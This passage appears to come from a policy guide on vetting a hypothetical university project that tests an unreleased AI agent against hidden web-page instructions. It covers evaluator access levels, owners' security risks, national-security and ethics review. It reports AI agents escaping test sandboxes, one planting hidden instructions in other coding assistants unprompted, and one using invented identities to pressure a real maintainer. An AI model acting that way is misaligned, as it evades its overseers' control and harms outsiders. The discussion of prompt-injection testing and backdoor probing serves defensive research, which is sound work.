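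| Weights or full internal access | The model's parameters, or complete control over its internal workings | The most, including hidden behaviour that no question triggers | The whole model, if somebody copies it |

Reduced safeguards are better treated as separate from depth of access. A team can receive a version of the model without refusals and still see only its answers, which is how Charnock and colleagues classify this kind of access. A team with the weights can also study a model whose refusals are fully intact. An application should request the level of access and any reduction in safeguards separately, and justify each.

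#### Why questions alone can miss a weakness

A model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, and any test tries very few of them, so the results depend heavily on which questions the testers think of. Charnock and colleagues add that question-and-answer methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

Even a weakness that the testers do think of can escape them if it is rare. Suppose the invented agent obeys a particular hidden instruction in 2% of runs. The team tries 20 wordings, so its 2,000 runs allow 100 for each. If the runs are independent, the chance that it sees no obedience at all for this wording is

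0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

In about one case in eight, the team would record a working attack as harmless.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one. If the team can read these probabilities, it can see from a single run that, for example, the forbidden tool call had a probability of 2% when the agent chose its next action, even if the agent did something else. Without them, the team would need dozens of runs to get the same information.

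The method works less well for agents than for single answers. When an agent writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may largely determine which tool it names, so the probability at that point depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. The team would still need repeated runs to cover different lines of reasoning. Alternatively, it could test fewer wordings. With five wordings and 400 runs for each, the chance of missing the 2% weakness altogether falls to about 0.03%, and the company doesn't have to reveal any internal signals, but the team tries fewer ideas.

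#### Fine-tuning and weights

Fine-tuning lets testers look for dangerous abilities that a model's later training may have taught it not to show. A small amount of further training can bring such an ability back, which gives testers a better idea of the worst the model can do. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune or download the model. If the company keeps its agent on its own servers and lets nobody retrain it, an outside attacker cannot use this method.

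With the deepest access, researchers can attack the model's internal state instead of its inputs. They can also use probes, small programs that try to detect from that internal state whether, for example, the model is hiding an ability. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate risk assessments. Their evidence comes from models with published weights, because outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model when they wrote in January 2026.

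Researchers can have full internal access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights. They can run experiments on the owner's servers through an interface that returns the model's internal activity but not its weights, or they can work on the owner's premises. This considerably lowers the risk of theft but does not eliminate it, because researchers have worked out parts of a model from what an interface returned.

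#### How strong the case for deeper access is

Charnock and colleagues argue that with deeper access, testers miss fewer dangerous abilities and wrongly call fewer harmless models dangerous. The mechanisms are plausible, and some of the experiments they cite support them. But their paper is a literature review and does not measure how many more flaws a team would find with internal signals than without them, or whether that gain would outweigh the added risk for a particular model. They consider grey-box access clearly feasible for the leading companies today. They also acknowledge that they relied on public information, so the access companies actually give may differ from what they describe.

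Besides depth, they recommend negotiating time and information about the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools and the results of the company's own tests. A team with only a few days can't make much use of a thick file of documents. Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time, because the team needs fewer runs to reach a firm result, but documentation can't reveal a backdoor that only an internal examination can find.

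Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but assign different contents to them. The model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions belong to AL1 in the first paper and to AL2 in the second. A company and a university could therefore sign a contract for "AL1" and then disagree about whether the team may read the agent's reasoning. The contract should list the individual items the team may access.

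### What the model owner risks

Hurel and colleagues identified seven security risks of outside access, drawing on consultations and three workshops that together involved 39 experts. Each risk affects the terms that an owner will demand.

Three of the risks concern the model itself. Someone may steal it, learn enough about the training process to rebuild it, or tamper with it so that it behaves differently for every later user. Theft doesn't always require deep access. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have sent automated questions to OpenAI's models on a large scale and trained its own models on the answers. If so, DeepSeek needed only the access that any paying customer has.

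Two more risks concern access to the model. Testers or intruders may get round its safeguards, or a thief may take over a tester's login. Google reported a theft of the second kind in August 2025. Thieves stole access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of data without needing the companies' own passwords. Thieves could reach an unreleased agent in the same way by stealing a university's login.

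The last two can begin without ill will, when sensitive material becomes public by mistake or a login still works after the project has ended. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recall the copies, which makes this the strongest argument against giving weights to a university. The example for forgotten logins is weaker. An Anthropic contractor left a folder open to the public, which is another accidental exposure, and nobody is known to have misused it.

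Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk rises gradually with access and that seemingly harmless access can be a first step towards something worse. They recommend matching controls to the particular risk instead of imposing blanket restrictions. This implies time-limited accounts, access to no more than the task requires and limits on the data that leaves the host.

Hurel and colleagues' list of threats calls for some caution. Google, which owns models of the kind under discussion, supported the project, and AI companies took part in the workshops. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples did not happen during outside evaluations. They leave out testing by government regulators, so the list does not directly apply to a state host.

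The study has a larger gap, which became visible only after it appeared in May 2026. It deals mainly with harm that people cause, on purpose or by accident, and mentions but largely sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself. Two months later, agents under test were attacking outside companies, including some agents at Irregular, which Hurel and colleagues name as an example of an independent evaluator. An owner that relied on the seven risks alone would protect its model from testers but overlook the danger the model poses to outsiders.

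### A host and a depth for the invented project

The invented team should ask a shared research facility to host the sandbox, while the model stays on the company's servers. The facility runs the mock office, the tools and the software that connects them to the model. The two sites exchange only text. At each step, the facility's software sends the model the user's task and whatever the agent has just read. The model returns text, which may include a request to open a file or send an email, and the software carries out the request inside the mock office.

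This arrangement keeps the weights away from the university, so a careless student cannot repeat the LLaMA leak. The facility controls everything the agent can do, and it holds the logs, so the company cannot quietly remove an embarrassing run. The link to the company should still carry only messages to and from the model, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that was meant only to install software.

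The other hosts fit less well:

- **The NSA** has no duty to provide a test bed and has not announced one. Even if it opened one, vetting could take a long time or exclude the team member who is a foreign national.
- **CAISI and AISI** have the most relevant experience, but their agreements serve their own tests, and AISI's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far shorter than the twelve weeks the team needs. Either could still advise the host or repeat the most important runs.
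- **The company** would be the easiest choice technically and is the best fallback. The team would then need a complete copy of the logs on a machine outside the company's control, and a written right to publish that does not depend on the results.

The facility also has to be able to host the work safely. If its staff have never run an agent with reduced refusals, or nobody can stop a run at night, the company's premises are safer. AISI had far more experience than most universities, and its agents still went unnoticed for up to three days.

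As for depth, the team should ask for questions and answers with reduced safeguards, and for a few items that make the answers easier to interpret:

- the version with reduced refusals and the version that the company plans to sell, both frozen for the twelve weeks;
- the agent's written reasoning, unedited;
- control over the filters on what goes into the model and what comes out;
- the agent's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools.

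The second version is necessary because a weakness in an agent with reduced refusals may not exist in the product. If the hidden instruction works on both versions, the company has an urgent problem. If it works only on the version with reduced refusals, the safeguards are stopping the attack, and the next thing to test is whether a politer instruction would get past them. The agent's written reasoning can help show why it did not obey. The agent may write that the page contains a suspicious instruction, or it may not mention the instruction at all. This evidence is useful but not proof, because a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete.

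The team does not need internal signals at the start. It can use the first few hundred runs to discard wordings that clearly fail or clearly succeed, and use the rest to test the doubtful ones. If the rates are still too low to measure, it can ask for next-word probabilities and show the company why it needs them. Fine-tuning is not relevant to the team's question, because a stranger who plants text on a web page cannot retrain the agent. Access to the weights would add the most risk and is unnecessary for measuring how often the agent follows the planted text.

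They would be useful for finding out why it obeys. For that, the team can install a model with published weights on the facility's own machines and examine it as closely as it likes, without putting anyone's secrets at risk. This model can also serve as the second agent the team needs to check whether its attacks transfer.

Because the model runs on the company's servers, the company can read every hidden instruction as the team tries it. It could train the agent to resist those exact wordings and announce that the problem is solved, while slightly different wordings still worked. The contract should therefore forbid changes to the test versions during the twelve weeks and let the team withhold some wordings until the company has attempted a repair. The company will want a cap on the number of questions. Two thousand runs with dozens of steps each produce many tens of thousands of answers,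 and a thief who stole a login with no cap could collect far more.

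## Assessing the national-security implications beforehand

A national-security assessment is a judgement, made before a project starts, of how it could help or harm a state's security. For the invented university team, reviewers must judge whether 2,000 attempts to hijack an unreleased agent could give a hostile government something useful, and whether cancelling them would leave the company's future customers exposed.

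Two official reviews in the United States are similar to what is needed here, but neither covers an academic project that attacks an AI system. In one, federal agencies sort risky biology experiments. The other, which the government has been setting up since June 2026, tests how well new AI models can hack. The seven questions and four outcomes below are a proposal that borrows from both, not official practice.

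### Seven questions about the project

#### 1. What could the project produce?

Reviewers need a list of what the project will produce, but applicants tend to describe what they want to know. For the invented project, the list would include the agent's failure rate, a collection of hidden instructions that work, the logs of 2,000 runs, and any software the team writes to generate new instructions. The software is the most worrying because it could keep producing attacks after the company had blocked every instruction in the collection.

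Reviewers should allow for attacks that the team did not design, because the agent may come up with its own. One of AISI's agents planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants without being asked.

#### 2. How much uplift would that give?

Outsiders can already get past chatbots' safeguards. According to a report in The Indian Express, AISI's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by sending it thousands of automated questions, and they broke the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They are specialists, but academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. These attackers all addressed the model directly, so the examples do not show how easily a stranger could hijack this particular agent through a web page.

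The team can measure the uplift its own attack would give a criminal by trying published attacks first. Suppose the best published wording succeeds in 1% of runs and the team's best wording in 20%. A criminal who got 1,000 of these agents to read a doctored page would then hijack about 200 of them instead of ten. The uplift is those roughly 190 additional hijacked agents, at least until the company repairs the flaw.

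The baseline needs many runs because the weakness is rare. With 100 tries of the published wording, the team has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and any new attack would then look like an enormous advance. With 400 runs the chance falls to about 2%, but those runs use up a fifth of the project.

#### 3. Which important systems share the weakness?

Soldiers, civil servants and hospital staff increasingly use the same commercial models as everyone else. Insurance Journal reports that the Pentagon agreed with seven AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A flaw in one company's product can therefore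 affect all these places at once.

The invented agent is unreleased, so nobody depends on it yet, but an older version may already be in government use. The team can't find out whether it is, and the company may know but be forbidden to say. The reviewers therefore need an official with a security clearance to check and answer yes, no or unknown. They also need to know whether the weakness is confined to one company, which the team's test on the second agent, the one with published weights, shows.

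#### 4. Does a repair exist, and how long does it take?

Blocking one known wording may take the company a day. Training the agent to resist a whole family of attacks takes longer and may not work, because the model still receives instructions and other text through the same channel. The reviewers should ask the company how long it expects each fix to take and when it plans to release the agent.

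A repair may exist well before it is installed. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption while testing unreleased models, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report. They told the US government and said that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to newer protection by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. American and British authorities have set a goal of upgrading to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and no later repair will protect data they already hold.

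The invented project is in a better position because the company can postpone the release until it has dealt with the flaw. It can't hold back a competitor's agent that is already on sale, so the answer to question 4 is much worse if the attack also works on that agent.

#### 5. What would a foreign service gain by theft or through an insider?

A foreign intelligence service could steal a login, or recruit or pressure someone who has one. The reviewers should assess how useful a copy of each item on the list from question 1 would be to such a service, and for how long.

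Any serious intelligence service can pay for the team's labour, since four people working for twelve weeks make 48 person-weeks, about a year's work for one person. The service cannot easily buy access to the unreleased agent with reduced refusals, so the login is the most valuable thing to steal during the project. Afterwards, the collection of working attacks is the most valuable, until the company repairs the agent.

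There is little official practice in this area. The June order makes government access to a company's model subject to protection against insider risk, but does not define that protection. Insiders at the host and the company matter as much as the four researchers. The host considers the nationality of the team's foreign member, and any export rules that apply, when deciding whom to admit.

#### 6. What could an accident do?

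The reviewers should assume that the boundary has failed and ask what the agent could do next. This avoids an argument about the likelihood of failure, which nobody at OpenAI or Irregular estimated well in 2026. If the hypothetical agent got out, it could send emails to real people or delete real files. It might also be able to get into other systems, and the company should give the reviewers its own test results on that ability.

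The easiest way to reduce the security risk is to remove tools the agent doesn't need. If the team's research question concerns email and files, the agent doesn't need to run code, and without that ability it has far fewer ways to attack someone else's server.

#### 7. What is lost if nobody does the work?

A weakness stays in the agent whether or not anybody studies it. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the reviewers can expect the invented agent to have some too. Without the project, the company might find the weakness itself, or criminals might find it first.

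The loss includes only the results that no safer project would provide. An experiment on the model with published weights would show which kinds of hidden instruction tend to work, but not whether this agent is fit for sale. The team should say in its application how much of its question the safer experiment would answer.

### From the answers to one of four outcomes

The reviewers go through the answers in a fixed order.

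1. If an accident or a product of the project could cause deaths or stop essential services, and no available host can bring that danger down to an acceptable level, the project does not run in its present form.
2. If the findings would give large uplift against military, government or infrastructure systems, and the owners could not repair those systems before the findings were likely to leak, the project moves to a classified host, provided the state needs the result. If the state doesn't need it, the project does not run.
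3. If a worrying answer remains and a specific measure would deal with it, the project proceeds with conditions. Each condition names the person who checks it.
4. If no worrying answer remains, the project proceeds.

Reviewers should not combine the answers into a single score, because a project that did badly on the question about accidents could still get a respectable average by doing well on the other six. The value of the work (question 7) can justify accepting a small remaining risk, but it cannot make up for a missing safeguard.

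A classified host protects secrets, but an agent can break out of it as easily as out of a public laboratory if the barriers are the same. Reviewers who are worried about accidents should ask for better barriers or fewer tools. Moving the invented project to a classified host would probably exclude the foreign team member and prevent the team from publishing, so reviewers need a concern that only secrecy can address.

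Small changes to the project would change its outcome:

| Version of the invented project | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team tries published attacks on a small model with published weights, which can call only mock tools | Proceed | Almost no uplift, and little that an accident could do |
| The team carries out its plan in the mock office | Proceed with conditions | New attacks are likely, but the company can repair the agent before release |
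| A cleared official finds that military staff use an agent with the same weakness, and no repair is in sight | Move to a classified host | A leak would expose a system that the state cannot quickly replace |
| The team wants the agent with reduced refusals to work on the open web with real mailboxes | Do not run | An accident would reach strangers, and the mock office can answer the same question |

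The second row is the actual plan, and its conditions follow from the answers. The team spends its first 400 runs on the published baseline. The company removes the agent's ability to run code unless the team can justify keeping it. A cleared official answers question 3 before the first run. Any software that generates attacks stays on the facility's machines, and a second person has to approve each copy. The company also commits to a repair period before release, so that the answer to question 4 is a definite date.

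### Events that require a new assessment

An approval applies to the project as the reviewers understood it. AISI learned this in July 2026, when it was still relying on an earlier judgement about internet access although its models had become more capable. The following events should reopen the assessment:

- an attack works on a second, unrelated agent, or succeeds far more often than the published baseline;
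- the company supplies a new version of the model, deeper access or weaker safeguards;
- the agent gets a new tool or any connection to the outside;
- the agent or a researcher takes an out-of-scope action, or somebody outside the team obtains a login, a log or a working attack;
- a government body or an operator of infrastructure starts using the agent or a close relative of it;
- the company misses the repair date;
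- another laboratory reports an incident with the same model or a similar setup.

A team can easily overlook the last event because its own sandbox has not changed. AISI, for instance, went ahead with its tests after OpenAI had made its incident public.

Anyone on the project should be able to report such an event, and the affected runs stop until the reviewers have decided. Harmless runs can continue if the host can separate them with confidence. Official guidance has begun to address one of these events, in which agents act against their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers in this situation, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,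 developed the practices with the NSA's centre and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks.

### How the United States sorts risky biology

In gain-of-function research, biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to understand it. A successful experiment may help with vaccines, but it may also create the very pathogen they are meant to protect against. Reviewers of this research have faced this dual-use problem for much longer than reviewers of AI research have.

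The 2024 US policy relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026), a hostile account, sets out the order's terms. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, about ten months after the deadline, and the government released it on 28 July.

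According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the new policy replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors and looks at risk instead of relying on a list. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance on how to apply it, which puts the deadline in November 2026. The sorting works like this:

1. The reviewers ask whether the project involves a biological agent and one of seven outcomes. Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, another critical account, reproduces them. They include making the agent more harmful, helping it to resist treatment or escape detection, helping it to spread, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct one.
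2. They ask whether the result could have significant negative consequences for society.
3. If both answers are yes, they ask how likely the outcome is. Research that seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it gets no federal money.
4. Research that could "potentially" lead to the outcome can still get money after a closer review by the institution and the government. This includes a comparison of risks and benefits, a plan for reducing the risks, and a recommendation from an independent third-party body.

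Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences have to screen all their projects in the field, including those nobody suspects of being dangerous. An institution that makes false statements or breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

The hypothetical project falls outside the US government's policy on dangerous gain-of-function research because it involves no biological agent. Even in biology, purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, as Wain-Hobson (2026) explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But the White House science office will convene a group to follow developments that involve both AI and biology.

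Reviewers of AI projects should copy the policy's focus on outcomes. A list of dangerous models or attacks would be out of date within months, but a description such as "software that hijacks agents from several companies" will still fit a dangerous product next year. Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology, welcomes the policy's treatment of grey areas because no list can cover everything research will turn up.

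The drawback is that the policy's wording is vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording will cause more confusion about which studies the government will fund. Suppose the policy had an equivalent for AI, and one of the forbidden outcomes was an attack that works on many companies' products. One reviewer of the invented project thinks the chance of this is 10% and calls the project reviewable. Another thinks it is 40%, calls that a "substantial risk", and would cut off the project's funding. Under the seven questions, the same disagreement would matter less, because a flaw in software can often be repaired and the reviewers could attach a condition about transfer. Even so, each reviewer should write down a probability before the discussion, so that the others can see what the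 disagreement is about.

### The federal cyber tests

The June 2026 executive order set up a review of AI models before release. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could show such models to the government.

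A company that takes part first asks the government whether its model is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is above the threshold, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the reduction to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation.

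The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the government has not made most of it public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the White House would not disclose who else had seen it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

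| Subject | Public | Secret or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | They measure advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and the scoring (classified) |
| The threshold | The NSA's director decides who is above it | The threshold itself (classified) |
| The framework | Voluntary, with up to 30 days of access | The full text, which is not classified |
| Participants | Three companies reviewed a draft | Which companies take part, and whether any has submitted a model |
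| Trusted partners | The government helps to choose them | Any criteria, since the order contains none |

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name any companies, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy on a government network.

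The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies on 4 August that the tests would leave out open-weight models, a large group whose parameters anyone can download. A foreign intelligence service could use such a model without asking anybody, so the exemption covers the models that the government can control least after release. The second agent in the invented project has published weights, so it would also be exempt.

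#### What the cyber tests could tell the invented team

The tests assess a model rather than the project that the seven questions cover. A high score would mean the agent is good at attacking computer systems, which makes the answer to question 6 worse. It would not show how easily a hidden instruction can hijack the agent, which is what the team wants to know. An agent that is bad at hacking could still follow a hidden instruction to forward private mail.

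The team might not learn the score either, because the agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nobody outside the government knows what that means in practice. The reviewers should therefore ask the company whether the government has designated the agent as a covered frontier model. If the company is not allowed to answer, they should assume that the agent has been designated.

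The schedules of the two reviews could also conflict. If the government treated the university as a trusted partner, the government's 30 days would come before the team's twelve weeks, for a total of 114 days. The framework is voluntary, so the company could avoid the wait, but it should tell the team whether it plans to do so before anyone sets a starting date.

The seven questions overlap with official practice as follows:

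| Question | Biology policy | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Products | Seven dangerous outcomes | Covers the model's hacking ability, not a project's results |
| 2. Uplift | Not part of the definition | No public measure |
| 3. Shared systems | Consequences for society | Work with operators of infrastructure to find flaws |
| 4. Repair | Plan for reducing risks | A clearinghouse that sets priorities for software repairs |
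| 5. Theft and insiders | Bars countries, institutions and people of concern | Protection against insider risk, undefined |
| 6. Accidents | Plan for reducing risks | Not addressed, but the later voluntary incident practices are relevant |
| 7. Loss if not done | Comparison of risks and benefits | Not addressed |

Of the factors compared here, uplift has the weakest official backing, although the choice between an ordinary and a classified host depends heavily on it. Until agencies publish a way to measure uplift, the team's own baseline is the best evidence reviewers can get.

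### Objections to assessing research in advance

#### Nobody can foresee what research will find

The team needs 2,000 runs because it does not know which attacks will work. The encryption case supports this objection. The two companies were deliberately testing their models' cryptographic ability, so reviewers could have foreseen the kind of finding, but they could hardly have foreseen which mathematical problem would prove weak.

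The reviewers do know beforehand which agent the team will attack, which tools it has, who can log in and where the results will be kept. With this information, they can limit the damage even from a surprising result. Reopening the assessment when any of the listed events occurs addresses some of the remaining risk. But a researcher can discover a serious attack in an afternoon and will know about it before any reviewer does. The team therefore has to agree in advance to report such a finding to the host before discussing it with anyone else, and no assessment procedure can remove the need to trust them to do so.

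#### Secrecy hides weak judgements

The threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the June order provides no unclassified summary for Congress and no role for the government's auditors. Academic researchers and small companies cannot find out how the NSA set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals, which involve published criteria and records that courts and experts can eventually examine.

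She also gives a good reason for secrecy. If adversaries could study the tests, they could work out which attacks the government can detect. This justifies keeping the test tasks and perhaps the threshold secret, but it does not explain why the White House has withheld a framework that isn't classified, or why the order contains no criteria for trusted partners.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has defended the voluntary approach by arguing that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. This is an argument against fixed rules. It may be right about a list of test tasks, but published questions and reasons would go out of date much more slowly.

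For the invented project, the reviewers could publish the seven questions, the outcome and the conditions, but withhold the answer to question 3 and the details of any working attack. Outsiders could then at least see whether the reviewers treated similar projects alike.

#### A security agency may want to keep the flaw

Defense One, citing reporting by The New York Times, says the NSA is trying out Anthropic's Mythos model for both spying and protection. The agency uses the model to test the defences of US military networks, and it evaluates how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency in this position could gain from classifying a project whose findings it wants to use, which would leave the company's customers exposed.

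None of this shows that the NSA has kept a flaw in an AI agent secret. The agency knows things that no civilian panel does, including what foreign services are looking for and which systems run on classified networks. The conflict of interest is a reason to consult the agency without letting it decide alone. If the team reports each flaw to the company and the government at the same time, the agency can't keep the flaw secret from the company.

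### Who should decide, and who can appeal

People disagree about who should assess advanced AI, and each candidate has a different weakness.

The June order gives the NSA the decision on covered models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency both sets the standard and judges by it, so no outsider would catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the tests while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI companies. However, several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

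Hickok would have preferred a public standard and points to CAISI, which already tested models under voluntary agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, often on versions with reduced safeguards. But its budget is small, about $10 million for the year, compared with the £360 million the British government has committed to AISI. Hickok also cites news that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. AISI publishes research but keeps much of its work private too, and it has no power to regulate.

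External auditors hired by the companies are another possibility. Six companies that have signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor paid by a company can check whether the company follows its own rules, but should not decide whether outsiders may look for flaws in the company's product.

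For a university project, the best arrangement is a small panel appointed by the host. This is again a proposal and not official practice. Its members should include a specialist in attacks on AI from another institution, and somebody from an organisation that would suffer if such an attack worked, such as a hospital or a utility. The other parties have limited powers:

- The cleared official answers questions 3 and 5 and advises on the outcome, but has no vote.
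- The model owner has no vote either, because it can already stop the project by withholding the model.
- The host may refuse a project that the panel has approved, since it answers for what happens. It may not run one that the panel has refused.

The government keeps its own legal powers to classify information or restrict exports, and no panel can overrule them.

The June order offers no model for appeals. It creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company or researcher cannot rely on it to challenge a designation. The proposed procedure should let the team appeal against a refusal, a condition or a move to a classified host. It should also let the model owner and the cleared official appeal against an approval, because a panel can be too lenient.

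A second panel from other institutions should hear the appeal and decide within ten working days. That is a sixth of the hypothetical team's twelve-week project, so the appeal should come before the project begins. If the first decision rests on classified facts, the team should still learn which of the seven questions decided it, and a member of the second panel with a security clearance should examine the facts directly.

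## Reviewing the ethics of the project

An ethical review covers harm to people, while the national-security assessment covers harm to a state and the systems it depends on. The ethical review includes harm too small to interest a security official, such as a stranger losing an afternoon to dealing with a fake email. Universities have run ethical reviews for decades, but the hypothetical project could go through one without anyone examining its main risks.

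### Why a university board may decline to look

In the United States, the usual reviewer is an institutional review board (IRB), a university committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or data through intervention or interaction. The hypothetical team studies an agent in a mock office full of invented files. Under this definition the project has no human subjects, so a board would probably decide that it falls outside the board's authority.

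Even a board that accepted the project for review would have to ignore much of the harm it could cause. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the government's instruction that boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. The board could therefore consider a volunteer's privacy, but not the harm to other people if somebody later used the team's methods to hijack their agents.

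Computer-security researchers met this problem before AI agents existed. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), an ethical guide funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, recommends asking whether research could harm humans instead of whether it has human subjects. Researchers can hurt someone by interfering with malicious software on that person's computer or with the controller of their medical implant, even though neither is a human subject. The invented project needs a review by this test, because its agent could harm strangers if it got out of the mock office.

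The team should ask its university's board for a written decision before the first run. If the board declines to review the project, the host at least knows that nobody has reviewed its ethics yet. An exemption means only that the board's rules do not apply, and the team should not present it as approval.

### The four Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* takes three of its four principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. The last column lists proposed questions for the invented project.

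| Principle | What researchers should do | Question for the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent, and consider people who are affected without being subjects | Who could meet the agent, or turn up in its logs, without having agreed to it? |
| Beneficence | Assess harms and benefits systematically, and reduce the harms | What could a run do to these people, and would a safer experiment give the same answer? |
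| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly | Who gains from the findings, and who suffers if an attack gets loose before a repair? |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for them | Which laws and contracts apply, and who answers in public if something goes wrong? |

The copied web pages are the most likely place to find data about people who have not consented to the research. A page taken from a real company's site may contain employees' names, telephone numbers and customers' complaints, all of which end up in the logs. When asking everyone for consent is impractical, as it would be here, the Menlo approach is to protect the data or remove whatever identifies people. The team can replace real names with invented ones before it loads the pages.

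The plan deceives nobody, because only software reads the mail in the mock office. That would change if the team recruited office workers to use the agent without telling them about the hidden instructions. The workers would be human subjects, the university's board would have to approve the study, and the team would normally have to explain the deception to the workers afterwards. An escaped agent could also deceive people the team never recruited, as the AISI agent did when it used invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

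On beneficence, *The Menlo Report* describes a researcher who runs live malicious software on his own machine to study it. Despite several layers of protection, the software might infect other computers. Reviewers should weigh that risk against what computer users already face every day and against the value of understanding the software. By this standard, one stray message from the invented agent would do little harm, because people already receive so much spam. The comparison only works for small harms, though, because losing patient files hurts a hospital just as much when other hospitals have already lost theirs to criminals.

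Justice is harder to satisfy. The company gets an inexpensive security test and its customers get a safer product. If the attack also works on a competitor's agent, that agent's users bear a risk and gain nothing until the competitor learns of the flaw and fixes it. Attackers may well exploit it before then.

The people who run and pay for the project have interests too. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) describes the pressure on researchers to publish, win tenure and deliver what they promised in grant proposals. A funder wants results before the grant runs out. The company wants to hear that its agent is safe, or at least to learn of any problems privately. None of this is improper, but the application should list who pays, what each party hopes to get and who could lose a job or a contract over the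 result.

An ethics board can waive the need for consent, but its waiver does not protect the team from privacy or trespass laws that require permission. The team should check the terms of the websites it copies, its contract with the company, and data-protection law in every country where it will store the logs.

### Staff who read harmful output

Most of the project's output will be dull emails, file lists and tool calls. But some hidden instructions may tell the agent to threaten a colleague or send sexually abusive messages, and it may comply because its refusals have been reduced. A person has to read the result to judge whether the attack worked. A university ethics board may overlook the risk to that person because they are not a research subject.

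The amount of reading is manageable. If people read one run in ten in full, at half an hour each, that makes 100 hours over twelve weeks, or about two hours a week for each of the four researchers. The host can therefore afford some precautions:

- It tells readers beforehand what kinds of material to expect, and lets them refuse a category without giving a reason.
- Software sorts the logs first and hides the worst passages until a reader chooses to open them. Someone has to check the sorting on a sample, since software will misjudge some passages.
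- Nobody reads disturbing material alone or for a whole day, and paid counselling is available during the project and for some months afterwards.
- Readers know whom to call if they find something that is illegal to possess, and they do not copy it or pass it around.

The Menlo principles let research subjects withdraw without negative consequences, and staff should be able to do the same. A doctoral student whose supervisor leads the project may have a right to refuse that she cannot use in practice. The host should name someone outside the team whom she can tell, instead of her supervisor, that she wants to withdraw.

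### Minnesota: nobody asked beforehand

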